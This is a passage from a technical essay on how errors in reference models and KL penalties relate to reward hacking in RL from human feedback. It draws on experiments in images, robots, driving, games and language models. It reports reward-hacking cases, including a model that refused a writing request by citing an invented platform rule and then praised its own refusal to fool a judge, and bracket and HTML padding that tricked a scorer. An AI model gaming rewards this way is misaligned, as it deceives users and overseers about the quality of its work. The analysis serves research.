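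Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a related limit for a simple class of policies. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between an output's probability under the best penalized policy and its probability under the reference. It is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the reference before a high reward appears by chance. Any algorithm that learns by sampling needs a running time of at least about the smaller of this coefficient and exp(R/β), where R is the maximum reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Because exp(R/β) grows quickly as β falls, the stranger behavior that a weaker penalty permits also takes longer to find in the worst case.

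### Paths of small improvements

A search can find a rare output one part at a time. Suppose an exploit has three parts, each with a probability of one in a thousand given the parts before it, so the whole exploit has a probability of one in a billion. If only the complete exploit earns a reward, a sampler needs about a billion tries to see it once. If each part earns a little reward, the sampler finds the first part after about a thousand tries, and training makes it common. The second part then takes about another thousand tries, and so does the third.

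The silent teacher probably emerged gradually. Behavior that takes 20 nats to force would almost never appear by chance in 6 million training steps, but a single empty reply could earn some reward before the agent had learned complete silence.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, show how much such a path can matter. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model puzzles in a programming notation they invented, based on an old online game. The model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Rewarding only programs that passed every test failed, because there were no successes to reinforce. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed helped for about 100 steps, but then progress stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct.

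The researchers then used the partial reward as a warm-up and switched to the strict one. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 percent of the programs passed, and then the rate jumped to nearly 100 percent. These programs were useful, but a flawed reward that gives partial credit could lead a policy to an exploit in the same way. Because the jump came after such a long plateau, a developer who sees no exploit for hundreds of steps can't conclude that the search has failed.

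Partial credit doesn't always help an optimizer find a rewarded answer. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested methods that encourage varied responses, credit individual steps or reward partial progress on a graph search task in which no sample earned the final reward. All of these methods failed, but mixing in easier versions of the task worked.

Other kinds of search rely less on luck. Gradients can show which small changes to an output would raise its score, and a planner can compare many courses of action before taking one. The theorem by Cohen and colleagues assumes an extreme version, in which the agent searches directly through possible policies, so exploration is no obstacle. Their theory therefore describes what the KL limit permits, not what present-day training will find. As optimizers improve, training should find more of what the limit permits.

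### Why more search finds larger errors

Selection makes the problem worse even if B's errors are modest on average. Suppose the reference errors of many candidate outputs are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 nats. B is then within a factor of 7.4 of the human probability for about two thirds of the candidates, but the largest error grows with the number of candidates.

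| Candidates | Expected largest reference error, in nats | Factor by which B overrates that output |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 650 |
| 1 million | 9.7 | 17,000 |
| 1 billion | 12.2 | 195,000 |

The largest error grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, but the typical error is a poor guide to its size.

The mean of zero is a simplification. If the candidates are samples from B and their errors are exactly normal, the mean is half the variance, or 2 nats, because the probabilities under H must also sum to one. The largest error among a million candidates would then be nearly 12 nats.

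The table also assumes that the search picks the output with the largest error, but the optimizer only has access to B, which may rate an output highly because people often write it. Suppose the candidates' true log probabilities have a standard deviation of 2 nats, the same as the errors, and are independent of them. The candidate that B rates highest among a million is then about 13.8 nats above average, and on average half of that, 6.9 nats, is error. If the standard deviation of the true log probabilities is 4 nats instead, the error falls to about 4.3 nats.

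The table is too pessimistic because real errors are not independent. Two sentences that differ by one word probably share most of their error, so a million variants of a thousand sentences may behave like only a thousand independent candidates.

The normal distribution probably makes the estimate too optimistic. Loops and empty replies can form separate clusters with large errors, which a curve fitted to ordinary sentences would miss. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) found a similar problem when it used small samples of prompts to forecast how often models would produce particular harmful outputs. A log-normal curve moderately underestimated the extreme cases, and so severely underestimated how often the behavior would occur. A method fitted to the tail did much better. The paper measured output probabilities rather than reference errors, but fitting a curve to ordinary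 cases carries the same risk for both.

### Image models that give foreign pictures a high likelihood

The clearest evidence that a model can favor inputs unlike its training data comes from images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a model that computes an exact probability density for any image, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles. They then used it to score pictures of house numbers. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, the average number of bits it takes to encode each color value with the model, so lower numbers mean a higher likelihood.

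| Training images | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | New images of animals and vehicles | 3.464 |
| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 2.389 |
| House numbers | New house numbers | 2.057 |

Each image has 3,072 color values, so the model rated an average house-number image about 2,300 nats more likely than an average CIFAR-10 photo, the kind it was trained on. Two other types of image model showed the same effect, and it persisted throughout training. A model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 photos as more likely.

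Nalisnick and colleagues explain the effect in a simplified version of Glow by the means and variances of the two sets of images and the curvature of the model's density. For example, if someone fits a bell curve to widely spread values, values packed tightly around its center get a higher average density than the values it was fitted to. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple images always got the highest likelihoods and complex ones tended to get the lowest. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) reports very high likelihoods for sketches, which the training data barely covered.

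A high likelihood alone does not make an output easy to exploit, as with the run of 100 heads from a biased coin. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argue in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that inputs that resemble the training data belong to the model's typical set, which may not be where the density is highest.

We can roughly estimate the KL from the table. If a policy produces house numbers with the same distribution as the real ones, its KL from the photo model is the average number of bits the photo model uses to encode a house number, minus the entropy of house numbers. That entropy is at most 2.057 bits per dimension, because a model trained on house numbers can encode them at that rate. The KL is therefore at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 700 nats for an image with 3,072 dimensions. A filter that accepted every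 image above some likelihood would let the house numbers through, but a KL penalty on this policy would be very large.

*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) compared ordinary sampling from diffusion models with a search for their most likely images. Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise in steps. Steering this process toward the most likely images produced blank pictures, cartoons or blurry photos, depending on the noise level at which the steering began. The training data contained no cartoons, and ordinary sampling never returned images this likely. In one test, none of the 512 ordinary samples made from the same starting point as a steered image was more likely than that image. On a set of face photos, adding blur always raised the likelihood.

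Like loops in text, these images contain little information and turn up when someone searches for high-probability outputs. But an image model spreads its probability over thousands of values, so forcing it to produce even a simple picture can add up to a large KL, whereas a loop in text adds little KL after its first few tokens.

### Strings optimized against reward models

For language, the closest experiment targeted the reward model instead of the reference model. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to find responses that one reward model scored highly and another scored very low. They took this disagreement as a sign that a response was unusual and probably bad.

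The first test used a large reward model in place of human judgment. For 99 percent of the training prompts, the policy found a response that the target overrated. Ordinary training against the target found one for only 8 percent, even when continued for three times the best number of steps. Many of the responses from ordinary training were still good, with small quirks such as too much formatting.

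The researchers then attacked three leading reward models, and each had a different weakness. A 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, a 70-billion-parameter model gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a 340-billion-parameter model gave them to text without punctuation. Human judges judged the high-scoring response to be the worse one in 79 to 100 percent of cases.

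The gap between 99 and 8 percent shows that a reward model can have many errors that ordinary training rarely reaches. The directed search used a second reward model to identify responses that were likely to be bad. Ordinary training doesn't have this help, so the search results overstate how often an ordinary optimizer would reach these errors.

The experiment doesn't show whether the reference policy also overrated these strings. Bukharin and colleagues call the strings out of distribution, but they based this on how much reward models disagreed and didn't report the probabilities that the reference policy assigned to the strings. The search's reward also included no penalty for diverging from the reference policy.

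The three weaknesses probably differ in how much KL it takes to exploit them. Language models copy earlier text easily, so repeating the prompt may take little KL after the first few words. Leaving out punctuation may take several nats at the first sentence and less once the text has set the pattern. Inserting one exact piece of gibberish would take about 11 nats per token, but a policy that varied the gibberish could use much less, as with the random strings discussed earlier.

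### Strings that the penalty does stop

Many optimized strings are very improbable under a language model. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) found that strings optimized without regard to fluency usually turn into gibberish with high perplexity. A simple perplexity check detected all the strings tested, and optimizing was harder when the perplexity also had to stay low. A policy that always wrote one such 20-token string, at 11 nats per token, would be 220 nats from B, while the budgets in the experiments described so far were 20 nats or less.

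Optimized strings can score as fluent under a language model and still read oddly to people. Interpretability research gives milder examples. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) describes its fluent prompts as mildly out of distribution, and *ADAPT* (2026) found that a fluency term did not significantly change people's ratings of how interpretable the results were.

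Even a fluent string can take a lot of KL to force. Human text averages 2.5 nats per token under GPT-2 Large, so a budget of 20 nats would cover only about eight tokens of a fixed string. With that budget, an optimizer can regularly produce long overrated outputs only if many different strings earn the reward, or if the text becomes easy to predict after the first few tokens.

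## Does the same failure appear in robots, driving and games?

Robots and cars are controlled by numbers, such as a steering angle or motor force, so their imitation models make different mistakes than language models do. Some give high probability to actions that no person takes, and others are far too certain in situations that the demonstrations don't cover. In published experiments, these errors mostly made systems learn slowly or settle on poor actions. None of the experiments in this section produced anything like the silent teacher, probably because their rewards, such as winning a game or arriving without a crash, were close to what the designers wanted.

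### A steering model that points at the obstacle

Suppose drivers approach an obstacle at position 0 and steer around it, half of them to around −1 and half to around +1. On each side, their positions follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2. An engineer imitates all the drivers with a single Gaussian, a common choice for continuous actions. The best-fitting Gaussian matches their mean, 0, and their variance, 1² + 0.2² = 1.04. Its standard deviation is therefore about 1.02, and its peak is on the obstacle.

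At position 0, the probability density is 0.39 under this imitation model B and about 0.000007 under the human policy H, so the reference error is about 10.9 nats.

Unlike the rare junk in the earlier example, this error is easy to see in the training loss. The fitted curve's loss is 0.94 nats per decision higher than a perfect model's, while the junk added only 0.001. But no other single Gaussian does better. A narrow curve over the drivers on the right would predict those on the left so badly that the average loss would rise from 1.4 nats to about 25. More data would not help either, because a single Gaussian has the wrong shape.

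The table shows how the KL penalty treats three policies, each a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Center of the policy | KL from the fitted curve B, in nats | KL from the drivers H, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (passes on the right) | 1.63 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 3.8 |
| 0 (straight at the obstacle) | 1.15 | 9.1 |

Moving the car from the right-hand side to the obstacle reduces the penalty by about half a nat, even though it takes the policy 8.4 nats farther from human driving. The penalty therefore pushes the car toward the obstacle, and only the reward can keep it to one side.

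A reward that penalizes crashes can correct the imitation model's error fairly easily. Suppose the car crashes whenever its position is within 0.3 of the obstacle. Human drivers do this about once in 4,300 trips, while a car that samples from the imitation model B does it in 23 percent of trips. If each crash subtracts C from the reward, the optimal policy crashes as rarely as people do once C is about 7.2 times β, the weight on the KL penalty. But if the designers reward the shortest path and forget to include crashes, a policy can hit the obstacle on every trip with a KL of only 1.5 nats from B, compared with 8.4 nats from the human drivers.

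Wang, Hunt and Zhou (2022), in *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of a badly shaped imitation model in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns only from recorded actions and can't try new ones. Their test data contained 10,000 actions in a square, grouped in four tight clusters, one near the middle of each side. A single Gaussian put its highest density near the center of the square, where there were no actions. A more flexible model found the four clusters but also put high density between them.

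They then gave each cluster a different average reward and trained several methods that keep the policy near the recorded actions. One method, which adds an imitation loss to a policy with a single center, never settled on the best cluster. A second mostly chose actions in the corners of the square, where its imitation model had wrongly placed them. A third spread its actions at random. A diffusion policy, which generates actions the way diffusion models generate images, copied all four clusters and then moved to the best one.

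Not all of these methods used the KL penalty from the earlier sections, so the test shows the effect of a bad shape but not the exact arithmetic of the steering example. The diffusion method also did better on a standard set of simulated robot tasks, averaging 88.0 on walking and running tasks, compared with 77.6 for the best older method. Only part of that gain comes from a better imitation model, because Wang and colleagues also changed how the reward guides the policy. When they replaced only the imitation model in an older method, the average on three of the tasks rose from 105.1 to 106.0.

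A more flexible model may be harder to learn accurately from limited data, according to *Expressivity and Statistical Trade-offs in Diffusion Policy Learning* (2026). In the steering example, a model with two peaks would be enough.

### An imitation model that is too certain

The steering model spreads probability too widely, so it overrates an action that people avoid. In the robot experiments by Rudner and colleagues, by contrast, the imitation model's variance collapsed far from the demonstrations, so it underrated sensible actions there.

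To check that the small variance had harmed learning, the researchers fixed a reference policy's average actions, which earned 60 percent of the best possible reward, and varied only its variance. As the variance shrank from 0.01 to 0.001, the robots learned less or became unstable, and smaller values caused numerical overflow.

The usual remedies of rewarding the imitation model for varied predictions during training and averaging several networks only partly prevented the collapse. The researchers also set a minimum variance of about 0.01 for all their neural-network imitation models, but this was not enough either.

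They solved this by replacing the neural network with a Gaussian process, a model that compares each new situation with the recorded ones. It predicts the expert's action confidently near a recorded situation and spreads its prediction over a wider range of actions far from all of them. They call it *non-parametric* because its capacity grows with the data instead of being limited by a fixed number of parameters.

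In the earlier example of a policy 0.5 away from the reference, widening the reference's standard deviation from 0.01 to 1 cuts the divergence from about 1,300 nats to about 1.9, so the robot can try other actions and learn from the reward.

The new reference gave the best results on all three simulated walking and running tasks. On a door-opening task, a robot hand reached a 90 percent success rate after 100,000 steps of practice, about a quarter as many as the previous leading method needed.

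The door task also provided the clearest test of the explanation. Every reference used the same average actions, which succeeded about 80 percent of the time on their own, and only the variance differed. The trained robot succeeded nearly every time with the Gaussian process variance, but with variances from neural networks its success rate never rose above 20 percent and later fell. A reference with too little variance therefore made the robot perform worse than copying the average actions would have.

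The Gaussian process works with little data, and on one running task a single demonstration worked as well as 15. But it is slower, and with 15,000 data points each round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12.

This solution depends on a reliable reward. A wide reference barely restrains the policy in unfamiliar situations, which is useful when the reward correctly indicates whether the door is open. If the reward is wrong, the policy can exploit it in those situations, where nobody has shown what to do. Cohen and colleagues' theory describes the same danger for an ideal imitator. Making the reference more cautious there would require a different correction.

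### Game players anchored to human moves

Games are a good test of flawed imitation models because researchers can measure both how well a system plays and how often it predicts human moves. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) starts from models that imitate people at chess, Go and the board game Diplomacy. Researchers in this area usually call an imitation model used as the reference policy an *anchor*.

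The imitation models played worse than the people they copied. The strongest chess model learned from players rated 1900 to 1999 on a popular website, but played clearly below that level except in very fast games. It learned to predict single moves and did not look ahead, whereas stronger players probably plan more deeply. Its reference error was that it gave too much probability to blunders.

Jacob and colleagues combined each model with a search that looks ahead to estimate which moves lead to a win and penalizes moving away from the anchor. The table shows how often the system's first choice matched the human move, with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points.

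| Game | Imitation model alone | With search, medium penalty | With search, weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Some of the settings that improved the predictions also won more than 90 percent of games against the imitation model alone. Optimizing for reward can therefore bring a policy closer to human behavior than the imitation model is. This happens when the reward correctly identifies the imitation model's mistakes, since people avoid blunders for the same reason the search does. If the penalty for departing from the imitation model is too weak, the search also moves away from human habits that the reward doesn't measure.

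Diplomacy is a harder case because seven players move at the same time and need to cooperate. The experiments used the version without messages, so players could signal only through their moves. With a strong penalty, the system predicted human moves as well as its anchor did and scored 1.4 times as much as the anchor when playing against copies of it. With a weaker penalty, it scored about 5 percent more than a search without an anchor and predicted human moves better.

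A limit on its search probably protected the Diplomacy system from bizarre moves. On each turn, the search considered at most 30 of the most likely actions under the imitation model. An overrated action with a probability of one in a million would almost never have been among them, whatever its estimated value.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes extending this method to training and entering the resulting agents in a tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 games had six human players and one agent. One of the agents, Diplodocus-High, had the highest rating of the 43 participants who played at least five games. Its average score was 27 percent, compared with an equal share of 14 percent. An agent trained by self-play without human data averaged 13 percent and ranked 32nd.

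The tournament also included an agent trained to do as well as possible against the imitation model. Such an agent can learn to exploit blunders that real people seldom make, much as the silent teacher exploited a simulated student that went along with it. The Diplomacy agent still averaged 23 percent against people, so the imitation model's flaws did not ruin its play, but both versions of Diplodocus did better. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this partly to training against simulated players with penalties of different strengths, which blunder less than the imitation model. The scores have standard errors of about 4 percentage points, and the researchers say the tournament alone does not clearly show which design is better. In a larger comparison between agents, the gap was wider, with Diplodocus scoring 28 or 29 percent and the other agent 18.

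### Driving agents anchored to half an hour of data

In driving, imitation models perform much worse than the humans they copy. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained one on 30 minutes of recorded driving. When it controlled all the vehicles in the training scenes, 50 percent reached their destination, 13 percent left the road and 14 percent collided.

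They then trained new agents from scratch with a reward for reaching the destination and a small penalty for departing from this anchor. In the same scenes, about 93 percent of these agents arrived and 3 percent collided. Agents trained without the anchor arrived as often, but in new scenes where the other vehicles replayed recorded human trips, they collided 27 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the anchored agents. Cornelisse and Vinitsky conclude that an anchor may not need to be nearly perfect, because the reward compensates for some of its faults.

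The anchored agents kept some of the anchor's tendency to leave the road. In the scenes with recorded drivers, they left it 9.3 percent of the time, compared with 7.0 percent for agents without the anchor.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach with about 20 billion simulated steps and varied the amount of human data used to train the anchor. The table gives rates in new scenes with recorded drivers. At-fault collisions exclude cases such as a recorded car hitting the agent from behind.

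| Human data behind the anchor | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

An anchor trained on 30 minutes of data cut at-fault collisions to a third. The remaining collisions were also milder. With a good anchor, only 2 percent involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23 percent without one. But every anchored agent left the road about twice as often as the unanchored agent, as in the earlier study. The margins of error are large enough that this could partly be chance, but it suggests that some of the anchor's faults survive training. The 10-minute anchor also raised the total number of collisions, perhaps because slower, more cautious agents are easier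 for a recorded car to hit.

A standard measure of realism rose from 0.680 without an anchor to 0.725 with an anchor trained on 30 minutes of data, and more data did not improve it. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest that the anchor's quality limited the score. They say they don't know how sensitive the results are to the anchor's flaws, or exactly how the reward corrects those flaws. All the tests were in simulation, with recorded or rule-based drivers instead of people who could react naturally.

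Both driving studies reverse the KL divergence, using KL(B||π) instead of KL(π||B). The reversed penalty is large when the agent stops doing something that the anchor often does, but much weaker against new behavior. If an agent follows the anchor half the time and does something else the other half, the reversed penalty is at most 0.69 nats per decision, however improbable the new behavior is under the anchor, while the usual penalty could be infinite.

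This difference limits what we can learn from the driving results about the failure in language models. The reversed penalty can't explode just because the anchor is too certain, which may help explain why these agents learned despite a crude anchor. But it also does little to prevent an agent from adopting a strange action that earns a high reward, even if the anchor correctly gives that action almost no probability. The driving agents therefore relied on the reward to rule out such actions. In the 2026 study, the reward penalized crashes directly, while in the 2024 study, an agent that crashed or left the road was removed from the scene and lost its chance of a reward.

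## How much reward hacking in current language models comes from the imitation model's errors?

Nobody knows, because researchers have rarely measured it. They often find strange text from language models trained for reward, and they usually publish samples with the reward each one earned, but seldom the probability that the reference model B gave it. Without that probability, readers can't tell whether a model wrote a garbled story because B overrated garbled stories, because the penalty was too weak, or because training used no penalty. Experiments from 2026 narrow the possibilities in a few cases.

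### Four explanations for the same text

One way to judge whether B's errors caused the hacking is to ask whether it would have stopped if the penalty had used the human policy H instead. The table applies this test to a made-up pattern, such as a garbled phrase in every story. The fourth column is the reward gain divided by β, which is the KL, in nats, that the gain can offset. As with the praise for poems, the pattern takes over when this number exceeds the KL needed to force it.

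| Explanation | Share of B's outputs / people's outputs | KL from B to force it, in nats | KL the reward gain can pay for | Would a perfect B have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B overrates the pattern | 1 in 100 / 1 in a million | 4.6 | 10 | Yes |
| The penalty is too weak | 1 in a million / 1 in a million | 13.8 | 20 | No |
| The reward overrates a human habit | 1 in 100 / 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 10 | No |
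| Training uses no penalty | 1 in a million / 1 in a million | 13.8 | Unlimited | No |

B's errors cause the hacking only in the first row. A low KL from B is not enough to show that B's errors are the cause, because a human habit such as flattery also has a low KL from B.

B still matters somewhat when training uses no penalty, because its errors affect which strange outputs appear in early samples and earn a reward. But its errors no longer affect how much the policy loses by producing those outputs all the time.

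### Damage from the reward alone

Early researchers on overoptimization, such as Gao and colleagues, mostly attributed it to errors in the reward. Kwa and colleagues studied extreme reward errors, which can cause overoptimization even when the imitation model is perfect.

Suppose B equals H, and for any number k there is an output that has probability e^(−k) and mistakenly earns a proxy reward of k², though it is no more useful than ordinary text. A policy copies B but switches to this output with probability 0.1/k. Switching every time would give a KL divergence from B of k nats, so switching this rarely gives at most 0.1 nats. The extra reward is 0.1/k × k², or 0.1k. At k = 100, about the improbability of one particular passage of 40 ordinary tokens, the extra reward is 10. At k = 10,000 it is 1,000. In both cases at least 99.9 percent of the outputs are still ordinary, so the policy is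 no more useful than B. If the mistaken reward grew only in proportion to k, the extra reward would stay constant as k increased, and the KL penalty would limit it.

This mechanism requires an unbounded reward. Many language models now train against a judge that scores each answer within a fixed range, so their reward hacking needs another explanation.

### A sweep of penalty weights

A direct way to test the penalty is to train the same model with several values of β. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, as part of a larger study of judges. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these examples to train smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the smaller judges and checked the results with the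 gold judge.

Judges that gave a score without first writing out any reasoning failed at every size. Most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them while their gold score fell, and using a larger judge only delayed the fall.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against the 14-billion-parameter judge with the KL penalty weight β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking was similar at every weight. They note that this agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty brought no measurable gain in gold reward.

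These KL weights allow a lot of divergence, even at the strictest setting. The algorithm samples eight answers to each prompt and divides the differences in reward by the group's standard deviation. Under the objective as printed, an answer that scores one standard deviation above its group's mean can therefore offset the penalty on roughly 1/β nats of KL, which is 1,000 nats at β = 0.001 and 10 nats at β = 0.1. An exploit worth two standard deviations could offset the penalty on 20 nats at the strictest setting, the same amount that the silent teacher had.

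Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the penalty as training goes on. Suppose the answers to a prompt become more alike and the standard deviation of their rewards drops from 1 point to a quarter of a point. At β = 0.1, an extra point of reward then offsets 40 nats instead of 10.

The sweep therefore gives only an upper limit on the KL that the exploits needed. An exploit that gains g standard deviations and persists at a weight of β needs at most about g/β nats. Raising β until the hacking stopped would have given an estimate. For example, if an exploit that gains two standard deviations stopped at β = 0.5, it would need about 4 nats. Liu and colleagues plot both judges' scores at each weight but not the KL, so their result fits any of the first three rows of the table above.

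They write that policies reached high training rewards when the weight was larger than 0.01, which is puzzling because a stronger penalty should make this harder. If they meant "smaller", the two largest weights held back the training reward without improving the gold score.

### An invented rule that fooled the gold judge

The results looked much better with judges that reasoned before scoring and had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. The gold scores kept rising, slowly at first and then quickly after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that Llama had learned to trick the gold judge too.

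In one example, the user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The model refused, citing an invented platform rule against writing essays. It then marked the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct and wrote out the rule, which banned exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers found this strategy consistently in more than 100 answers they inspected by hand.

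The gold judge was instructed to mark down answers designed to win a high score, but it treated the rule as real in its written reasoning and gave the answer a 9. The model that wrote the answer also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

This training used no KL penalty, so nothing discouraged the model from moving away from its starting point. But a penalty might not have prevented this behavior. Instruction-trained models often refuse requests, so a refusal may take only a few nats of KL. The praise after the false ending would probably take more at first, but it repeats the same claims many times, and each repetition takes less KL than the last. People would almost never write such an answer, so it could be a good example of an overrated output. However, the paper doesn't give its probability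 under the original Llama model.

### A penalty that prevented hacking

A KL penalty sometimes makes a large difference. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version, a simple program checked the answers. In the other, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters scored each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the correct one.

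The researchers compared training with no restraint, with a KL penalty, and with their own method, gradient regularization, which penalizes large gradients. This steers training toward policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly. The table shows the share of test problems solved.

| Reward | Model size | Before training | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
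|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When trained against the language-model judge without a KL penalty, the larger model lost almost all of its ability to solve the problems. Training without the penalty produced excessive brackets and new HTML tags, which fooled the judge. The KL penalty prevented the loss of ability.

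This result suggests that the starting model gave the exploit a low probability. If producing brackets and tags had required only a nat or two of divergence from that model, a modest penalty would not have stopped them. The missing penalty is therefore a more likely cause of this collapse than an error in the reference model. The evidence is weak, because the researchers repeated only the experiments with the smaller model, where the penalty raised accuracy by just 3.5 points.

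Both this experiment and the sweep by Liu and colleagues trained against a language-model judge, yet the penalty helped in only one of them. The exploits may have required different amounts of KL divergence, or one penalty may have been stricter than the other. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Training without a penalty

Developers might drop the penalty when a program checks the answers, because the reward is then hard to exploit and, as the first row of the table shows, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind two families of open models, GLM-4.5 and Olmo, left it out for tasks with rule-based rewards so that the models could move further from their starting point. The team behind Kimi, another open model, kept it to stabilize training.

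A run without the penalty doesn't penalize any text, so errors in the imitation model B can't reduce the penalty on strange text. Most evidence about the text these runs produce comes from smaller experiments, which often use judges or reward models. These are easier to fool than a program that checks answers.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) give one example in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B to write stories and compared their method with a baseline in which a judge scores each story against a fixed list of criteria. The baseline's training reward rose steadily, but its stories stopped improving after a few hundred steps. A score for repeated phrases rose from 11.51 for the starting model to 13.58 for the baseline. Some stories also contained what the researchers call non-English tokens, and one broke off mid-sentence with a cluster of symbols.

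The paper's printed objective has no KL term, and its experiments include one only as an addition to the paper's own method, so the baseline almost certainly had no KL penalty. If so, the stray tokens and extra repetition are not evidence that a penalty failed.

Motwani and colleagues sampled each token only from the 20 most probable, and only from those that made up the top 80 percent of the probability. If they generated the published story this way, the stray symbols had become some of the model's most probable choices at that point. Training had probably raised their probability well above its original level, so a penalty on departures from the original model would have applied to them.

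The repetition is harder to interpret because the comparison has no repetition score for human stories. Their own method, which compares stories in pairs and adds a new criterion every 100 steps, lowered the score to 7.52, well below the starting model's, so the starting model may already have been too repetitive.

Adding a KL penalty to their method removed most of the benefit. On one benchmark, its stories beat the starting model's 73.9 percent of the time without the penalty but only 50.5 percent of the time with it, which is no better than chance. On another, the win rate fell from 69.3 to 55.0 percent. A penalty strong enough to prevent strange text can also prevent most of the improvement.

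### Habits that reward models encouraged

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to reply to counseling clients and write short stories, using a reward model trained on human preferences for each task. In both tasks, the reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, while scores on an outside benchmark peaked and then declined. The counseling score, on a scale from 1 to 6, fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37.

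A second language model read 32 responses every five steps and listed bad habits that the reward model seemed to favor. For counseling, these included asking several questions at once, explaining techniques at length and restating what the client had just said. For stories, they included padding, repeated epilogues, characters who lecture each other, and garbled fragments with stray characters from other writing systems.

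Some patterns spread to most responses when the reward model was the only source of reward. The share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent. Nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The model's private reasoning mentioned the online forum behind the story prompts 59 percent of the time, up from 1 percent, although the reward model never scored the reasoning.

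The formula used for the silent teacher also gives a minimum KL for these shares. Going from 1 to 59 percent takes at least 2.0 nats. If one counseling reply in a thousand initially began with "Okay", reaching 60 percent takes at least 3.5 nats. Making a word that appeared in 1 percent of stories appear in all of them takes about 4.6 nats. The real policies moved further than this because they also changed in many other ways, but a KL budget of 10 nats would allow any one of these habits on its own.

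The penalty on these habits could be small even if B had no errors. Counselors do start sentences with "Okay", and people do write about galaxies, so a perfect imitation model would also give both habits a moderate probability, and a penalty based on H would hardly discourage them. They fit the third row of the first table, where the reward is wrong and the reference may be right.

The garbled fragments are the better candidate for a reference error, since human writers almost never produce them. But the list alone doesn't show that they raised the reward. The second language model looked for flaws in high-scoring responses, and a story can score well despite a garbled phrase. Inserting such fragments into otherwise identical stories would test whether they raise the reward.

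The researchers also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 response pairs targeting the counseling habits to the original 30,000 or so and retrained it. The policy exploited the new reward model too, mostly through different habits. The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on test data, 78.5 and 78.6 percent.

The loss in these experiments included a KL term, borrowed from Kimi K2.5, but the paper doesn't specify which policy the term measures divergence from. If that policy is the starting model, the habits grew despite a penalty for moving away from it. If it is the recent policy that generated the training samples, the term limits the size of each update but not the total drift over 200 updates. The two cases belong in different rows of the table.

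### Moving the reference during training

Some developers use reference resets, in which they periodically replace the reference with a copy of the current policy and continue training with the same penalty. Earlier work introduced resets to keep the KL term from overwhelming the reward.

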